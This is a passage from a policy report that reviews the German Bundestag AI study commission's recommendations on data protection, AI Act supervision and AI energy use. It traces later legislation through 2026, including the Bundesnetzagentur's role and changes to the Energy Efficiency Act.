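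Chapter 5.7 also deals with anonymised data. If a hospital deletes patients' names but leaves their postcodes, years of birth and admission dates, a neighbour who remembers the ambulance can find the right record. Deliberate de-anonymisation was not a criminal offence in 2020, and the commission wanted lawmakers to examine whether it should become one. Because the commission asked only for an examination, lawmakers could follow the recommendation and still decide against a new offence. An offence might deter data brokers, but it would also threaten researchers who attack data sets to show that the anonymisation is weak, unless the law exempted them.

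For health data, the commission recommended a phased, voluntary and revocable release in close consultation with the data protection authorities. If a patient revokes consent, a hospital can delete their scan and stop any future use, but a system already trained on the scan keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains it. German law has since moved away from asking patients first. Under the Health Data Use Act of 2024, researchers can apply to use data from electronic patient records unless the patient has objected. Patients still have a choice, but the data of those who never hear about it can be used, whereas the commission's proposal would have excluded it.

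The commission was firmer about the use of personal data in political microtargeting and personnel management. It wanted legal limits on the behavioural data that parties and platforms may use for microtargeting, and it wanted to prevent employers from collecting data for automated programs that the people concerned no longer consciously control.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to create legal bases for training AI systems on personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The federation of German consumer organisations (VZBV) commissioned an opinion on the draft, the *Gutachten „KI-Rechtsgrundlage“*, which assesses it from the consumer's side and proposes its own rule. If the amendments only confirmed that companies may rely on a legitimate interest and must weigh it against the interests of the people concerned, they would be close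 to the clarification the study commission wanted. Wider permission to train on sensitive data would be hard to reconcile with the study commission's wish to leave the regulation's basic principles unchanged.

### The Left's charge of 2023

Almost three years after the report, the Left accused the government of ignoring it. In the motion *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren* (printed paper 20/7419), Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) argued that the government's answers to two parliamentary questions showed that ministries and their agencies already used AI extensively without applying the study commission's recommendations for the public sector or those of the Data Ethics Commission. Petra Sitte had sat on the study commission. The claim is an opposition party's interpretation of the government's answers, and the motion gives no breakdown by system.

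The remedy closely followed the proposals of the project group on government. Specially qualified people should assess every AI system in the federal government using a standard set of risk classes, an independent body should evaluate each system once a year, and a public register should list them all. The Left also wanted people to be told what would have changed the decision in their favour. This is often more useful than an explanation of how the software works. For example, an applicant who learns that she would have received a benefit if her income had been 150 euros lower knows which figure to check.

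All other parliamentary groups voted against the motion in committee that November, mostly because of its demands for the EU AI Act. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023), printed paper 20/9285, records their reasons. The CDU/CSU objected that the motion would classify an application the same way in every context, and cited a project with autistic children as a good use of emotion recognition, which the Left wanted to ban in all cases. The same dispute over risk classes had arisen in 2020. The AfD feared prohibitive costs for small firms, and the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology. The SPD and the Greens agreed with several points, and the Greens said they were also working towards a register of AI in public administration. Nobody in the recorded discussion responded to the charge that the government had not applied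 the report.

### The AI Act and its German supervisor

The binding rules now come mostly from the EU, and some have been delayed. Under the AI Act as adopted, most duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as assessing benefit claims. According to Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026), some duties took effect on 2 August 2026, while the Digital Omnibus had postponed others. Each postponement extends the period in which an authority's transparency about risky software depends largely on older law and its own goodwill.

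Germany was also late, as the government presented its bill to implement the act only in March 2026. The Bundestag scheduled the vote for 11 June. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, gives the bill's number as 21/4594. A committee paper gives 21/4549, probably a slip in an unedited advance version. On 12 June, ntv's *Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026) reported that the law had passed. It took effect on 29 July, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026), and sets out responsibilities, fines and measures to promote innovation. In a press release that day, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal regulator of electricity, telecommunications and other networks, announced that it was taking on its central role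 immediately.

This departs from the study commission's preference for supervision by sector. The AI Act still keeps some sectoral supervision, generally leaving AI in regulated products to the existing product safety authorities and banks' systems to financial supervisors. A central authority gives companies a clear point of contact and brings scarce AI experts together in one place. In *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, welcomed this concentration and called for effective market surveillance to be set up quickly.

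The most sensitive dispute was over who should supervise the state's own high-risk AI systems in policing, migration, asylum and the courts. As Sombetzki (2026) explained to the Bundestag, the bill gave this task to an "independent" chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and two vice-presidents, although the AI Act generally assigns these fields to the data protection authorities. Comments from Hamburg on the earlier ministry draft argued that the chamber did not meet the act's requirements and that the act did not allow such a deviation. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, saw merit in giving AI supervision to an existing independent authority, but noted that the federal data protection commissioner is also one. The critics have a strong point, because people who fear a wrong match in a police database need a supervisor with experience of fundamental rights,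 and the data protection authorities have decades of it.

On 10 June 2026, the day before the scheduled vote, the digital committee also recommended rejecting a motion by the Greens for stronger supervision. The CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD voted against the motion and the Left abstained, because a newer resolution by the Greens already contained most of its demands. The Greens complained that supervision under the bill lacked staff, clear responsibilities and real independence (printed paper 21/6404). The AfD dismissed the motion as a way of creating more advisory boards for civil society.

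The Greens also insisted on a mandatory register showing where and for what purpose the state uses AI. The AI Act already requires authorities to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration are not public. A German register could cover everything else, including systems that an authority has decided are not high-risk, since those are the ones whose classification outsiders most need a way to check.

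## Energy use, resources and environmental benefits

A register like the one the Greens want would show where the state uses AI, but not how much electricity the systems consume. The commission devoted chapter 8 of the general report to consumption, although few of the ethics documents it cited mentioned sustainability.

The Bundestag's executive summary distinguishes "sustainability thanks to AI" from "sustainable AI". Software that forecasts wind power can contribute to sustainability, but it is sustainable AI only if it also uses little electricity and few raw materials. A model that uses few resources may still do nothing for sustainability, for example if it helps an oil company find new wells. The members stressed that AI is not "per se" economically, ecologically or socially sustainable and wanted the state to create conditions that favour sustainable innovation. A later Bundestag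 committee paper makes the same distinction and applies sustainability criteria to all AI systems, including those in finance and marketing.

### Hopes for grids, traffic and recycling

The members had high hopes for AI in power grids, traffic and waste management. Grid operators must constantly match supply and demand. If they expect 40 gigawatts of wind power and get 36, other plants, often gas-fired ones, have to fill the gap at short notice. Better forecasts make such gaps smaller. In traffic, software can time traffic lights so that drivers brake and start less often. At waste plants, cameras and a learning system can tell types of plastic apart, and purer plastic is easier to recycle.

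The commission cited pilot projects in which AI had clearly raised the share of recycled material, according to a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint. Pilot projects tend to have motivated staff and suitable waste, so nationwide gains would probably be smaller. The same passage gives expectations for traffic and grids but no results.

### Where the 300 tonnes come from

The chapter begins with a magazine headline from summer 2019 that called AI anything but green. According to the magazine, training one very large neural network once could cause over 300 tonnes of CO2 emissions, about five times what a car emits over its lifetime and more than 30 times what a person in Germany causes in a year.

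The figure comes from Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). They estimated 626,155 pounds, which is 284 metric tonnes but 313 American short tons, so "over 300 tonnes" is probably a conversion error. A more serious problem is that the figure describes an architecture search, in which a program tries many designs for a network and keeps the best, rather than one training run. The search ran for 979 million training steps, while training one base model took 300,000, so what the magazine presented as a single training was equivalent to more than 3,000.

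The estimate was far too high even for the search. David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, corrected it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021). Strubell and her co-authors had assumed that the search trained full-size models, but Google, which ran the search, had used a much smaller test task. This assumption made the estimate almost 19 times too high. Google's efficient chips and data centre accounted for most of the remaining difference. Google had an interest in a low number, but it also knew how it had run the search.

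| What the figure covers | CO2 in tonnes | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One training run of BERT, a language model from 2018 | 0.65 | Strubell and co-authors |
| Architecture search, first estimate | 284 | Strubell and co-authors |
| The same search, corrected | 3.2 | Patterson and colleagues |
| One training run of GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 552 | Patterson and colleagues |

The commission could not have known about the correction, which appeared about six months after its report, but the 2019 paper already made clear that the figure was for a search. The claim was nevertheless too low for GPT-3, the largest model of the time, which OpenAI had presented in May 2020. A single training run of GPT-3 caused nearly twice as much CO2 as the magazine's figure.

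Training is also only part of the total energy use. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Assuming for illustration that a chatbot uses 0.3 watt-hours per answer, 4.3 billion answers use as much. A service with a billion users who each ask one question a day would give that many answers in less than five days.

### The computer in a self-driving car

According to chapter 8.2, a self-driving car using 2020 technology needed about 2,500 watts for computing, which the commission put at 10 to 20 per cent of the power for driving. Over 500 hours a year, or a little under an hour and a half a day, the computing alone would use 1,250 kilowatt-hours. A person living alone in a flat may not use much more electricity than that in a year.

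The commission's figure of ten to 20 per cent depends heavily on speed, because the computer uses power even when the car is stationary. If the computer's 2,500 watts is ten to 20 per cent of the power needed for driving, driving takes 12.5 to 25 kilowatts, which is plausible for an electric car at about 80 to 125 kilometres an hour. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car that uses 15 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres needs only 4.5 kilowatts to move, so the computer adds more than 50 per cent to that. The commission's figure is much too low for a robotaxi that drives mainly in city traffic.

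### The recommendations and how to check them

Chapter 8.7 calls for more research into AI's potential for sustainability and makes several more specific recommendations.

| Recommendation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| A study of possible CO2 savings through AI in energy, industry, agriculture, housing and mobility | A published study gives a figure for each sector, after subtracting the AI systems' own emissions |
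| More support for green IT, including better use of waste heat from data centres | Budgets show more money than in 2020, and data centres report what share of their energy they pass on as heat |
| Research on "Sustainable Coding for AI" and a model university curriculum | The state funds projects, and universities teach the curriculum |
| Transparency about electricity and resource use over the whole life cycle | Outsiders can look up figures for a named system, from making the chips to scrapping them |
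| Binding rules on sustainable production and business models for recovering raw materials | A law sets duties and penalties, and recyclers recover more metal from old servers |

The curriculum is the easiest to check and probably matters least. The study is harder than it looks because the researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. If a landlord installs heating software and new windows in the same year, the energy bill doesn't show how much each saved.

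Waste heat is easier to measure. A data centre that uses ten gigawatt-hours of energy a year and supplies a tenth of it as heat can warm about 70 homes that each need 14,000 kilowatt-hours a year. But the homes must be close enough to connect to a heating network, and they need little heat in summer.

According to the OECD, Germany's AI strategy addressed the environment in both 2018 and 2020, and the government planned a 150 million euro programme on AI for the environment and climate. This plan is closer to the hope that AI will help the environment than to the demand to reduce AI's own consumption.

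### The "Sustainable AI" brand and the dispute over funding

The business group saw great potential in a "Sustainable AI" brand, provided that it had concrete, enforceable requirements. The executive summary describes such AI as optimised for energy and resource use and for the savings it can bring in operation. This description leaves open whether large savings can make up for high consumption. The group also used "sustainable" for economic and social aims, which would make it even easier for a seller to qualify.

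It has proved possible to define criteria for judging how sustainable an AI system is, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch pointed to 13 of them in a March 2024 handout for the Bundestag. Enforcement and public attention are harder to achieve. Germany's Blue Angel ecolabel has covered software since 2020 but is still little known. The Greens asked about the label in one of their 25 questions in 2020, none of which the federal government answered.

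The group's provisional summary, which the Bundestag published in December 2019, also records a disagreement about funding. The majority wanted the state to spend more on AI, especially on start-ups, applied research and infrastructure, and considered the planned three billion euros by 2025 modest compared with spending outside Europe. A minority held that only AI that serves the common good deserves funding. The summary does not name the members of this minority. They may have included the Left's Jessica Tatti and Florian Butollo, who both later dissented from the executive summary's chapter on business and work.

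The minority had a good argument, since advertisers will pay for better advertising software without help from taxpayers, while a small town may not be able to afford software that saves heat in its schools. As with risk classes, though, the same software can serve very different purposes, so a funding body could apply the minority's rule fairly well to individual projects but hardly to basic research. The final report partly follows the minority, calling for targeted public funding where AI could benefit society but struggles in the market, without excluding other AI from support.

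### The rebound effect and sufficiency

A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency leads to extra use that cancels part or all of the saving. Suppose route-planning software cuts the diesel a parcel firm needs per delivery by 20 per cent, so that the same number of deliveries takes 80 litres instead of 100. Deliveries are now cheaper, so the firm lowers its prices and customers order ten per cent more. The firm then burns 88 litres and loses 40 per cent of the saving. If orders rose by 25 per cent, the whole saving would disappear, and any larger increase would leave the firm burning more diesel than before.

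Better AI chips can also cause a rebound effect, but not all growth in AI's electricity use is a rebound, because people would use more AI even if the chips had not improved. *Rebound-Effekte durch digitale Leistungen und Produkte* (2026), a report from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), finds no simple remedy but identifies six policy levers, including a right to repair, a digital tax and taxes on raw materials and energy.

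The commission wanted its study of CO2 savings to take sufficiency into account. Efficiency means using less for each task, while sufficiency means getting by with less in total. In the parcel example, the researchers would have to count the extra orders and report a saving of 12 litres instead of 20. This would be useful, mostly for measuring the rebound effect, but it would not stop the extra orders. The recommendations that Schröder and Röspel reprint from chapter 8.7 include no tax or limit that would hold down total consumption.

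### Electricity use since the report

The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres worldwide had used 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. It forecast 945 terawatt-hours for 2030, almost twice Germany's total electricity consumption in 2024, according to the German electricity supplier EWS Schönau. Data centres currently account for 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use, according to a Bundestag paper that draws on the same agency. In Germany they account for about four per cent, according to the introduction to the Bundestag parliamentary question *Klimawirkung und Monitoring der Nachhaltigkeit der IT des Bundes bei Rechenzentren*.

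These figures include data centres that store e-mails or stream films. Greenpeace cites a forecast by the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, that electricity use for AI alone will rise from 50 terawatt-hours in 2023 to about 550 in 2030. That requires growth of about 41 per cent a year. Growth of 30 per cent a year would lead to only about 314 terawatt-hours, so the forecast is an uncertain basis for planning power stations.

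ÖAW-ITA's *Nachhaltige KI-Rechenzentren* (2025), a briefing for the Austrian parliament, puts the power density of AI data centres at up to 30 times that of conventional ones. It also warns that cooling takes a lot of water and that operators replace hardware quickly, which adds to electronic waste. This makes the commission's demand for rules on raw materials more pressing than in 2020.

### The Energy Efficiency Act

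Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in force since 18 November 2023, introduced the country's first statutory efficiency standards for data centres. It measures efficiency by PUE, the energy demand of the whole data centre divided by that of its computers. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other equipment use 20 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that reach the computers. As adopted, the act requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reach a PUE of 1.2. Older ones must reach 1.5 from July 2027 and 1.3 from July 2030. New centres must also reuse at least ten per cent of their energy, rising to 20 per cent for those that open from July 2028. The act goes further on waste heat than the commission, which only asked for more support.

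PUE does not measure whether the computing is worthwhile. An operator who doubles the number of servers and the cooling keeps the same PUE but uses twice the electricity. The act also covers few data centres. According to the campaign group LobbyControl, fewer than one per cent reach the act's 300-kilowatt threshold. LobbyControl also cites an expert report for the economics ministry, which found that data centres would use about 2.5 terawatt-hours more in 2030 without the act. Three 100-megawatt AI data centres running at full power all year would use slightly more than that.

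On 24 June 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill to cut the act back to roughly the minimum EU law requires. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) would raise the threshold to 500 kilowatts and change the heading of section 11 from "climate-neutral" to "energy-efficient" data centres. Operators would get more time to meet the efficiency rules and switch to renewable energy, according to Tageblatt's *Regierung lockert Effizienzregeln für Rechenzentren* (2026). The government expects the whole bill, which also covers other industries, to save businesses about 760 million euros a year.

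The bill also deletes section 15, which obliges data centre operators to tell each customer every year how much energy that customer accounts for. This matters for the transparency the commission wanted, because an AI company that rents servers needs that figure to work out how much energy its own systems use and cannot get it from the data centre's total.

The state-owned German Energy Agency, dena, called the ministry's April draft a clear weakening. AlgorithmWatch (2026) expected energy use to rise and cited a projection that Germany would consume 2,189 terawatt-hours of energy of all kinds in 2030 even under existing policy, compared with the bill's target of 1,867. Data centres account for only a small part of that gap, but that part is growing. For operators, however, the bill did not go far enough. The law firm Gleiss Lutz objected in its *Data centre update* that authorities would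 still judge the PUE on an annual average, which many operators find hard to meet.

The Bundestag held the first reading of the bill on the night of 24–25 September, according to *Bitkom zur Novelle des Energieeffizienzgesetzes* (2026). The Greens wanted grid operators to give especially efficient data centres priority for connections, as the Bundestag's *Grüne verlangen Umsetzung der EU-Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026) reports. This is a clever incentive, because a company waiting for a connection may care more about the date than about a fine. Environmental groups and industry disagreed over the bill at a committee hearing in October, which Oder (2026) previewed in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz*. Later that month, in *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, Burtscher (2026) accused the government of giving in to the big technology companies.

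### Energy figures under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to document each model's energy consumption. If the consumption is not known, providers may estimate it from the computing power used. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025.

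This only partly meets the commission's call for transparency over the whole life cycle. Providers have to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it or cover the manufacture and disposal of the chips. For high-risk systems, such as the housing benefit software, the act requires a description of the computing resources used in development but no energy figure. An authority that wants to compare the electricity use of two such products would have to ask for the figures in the tender.
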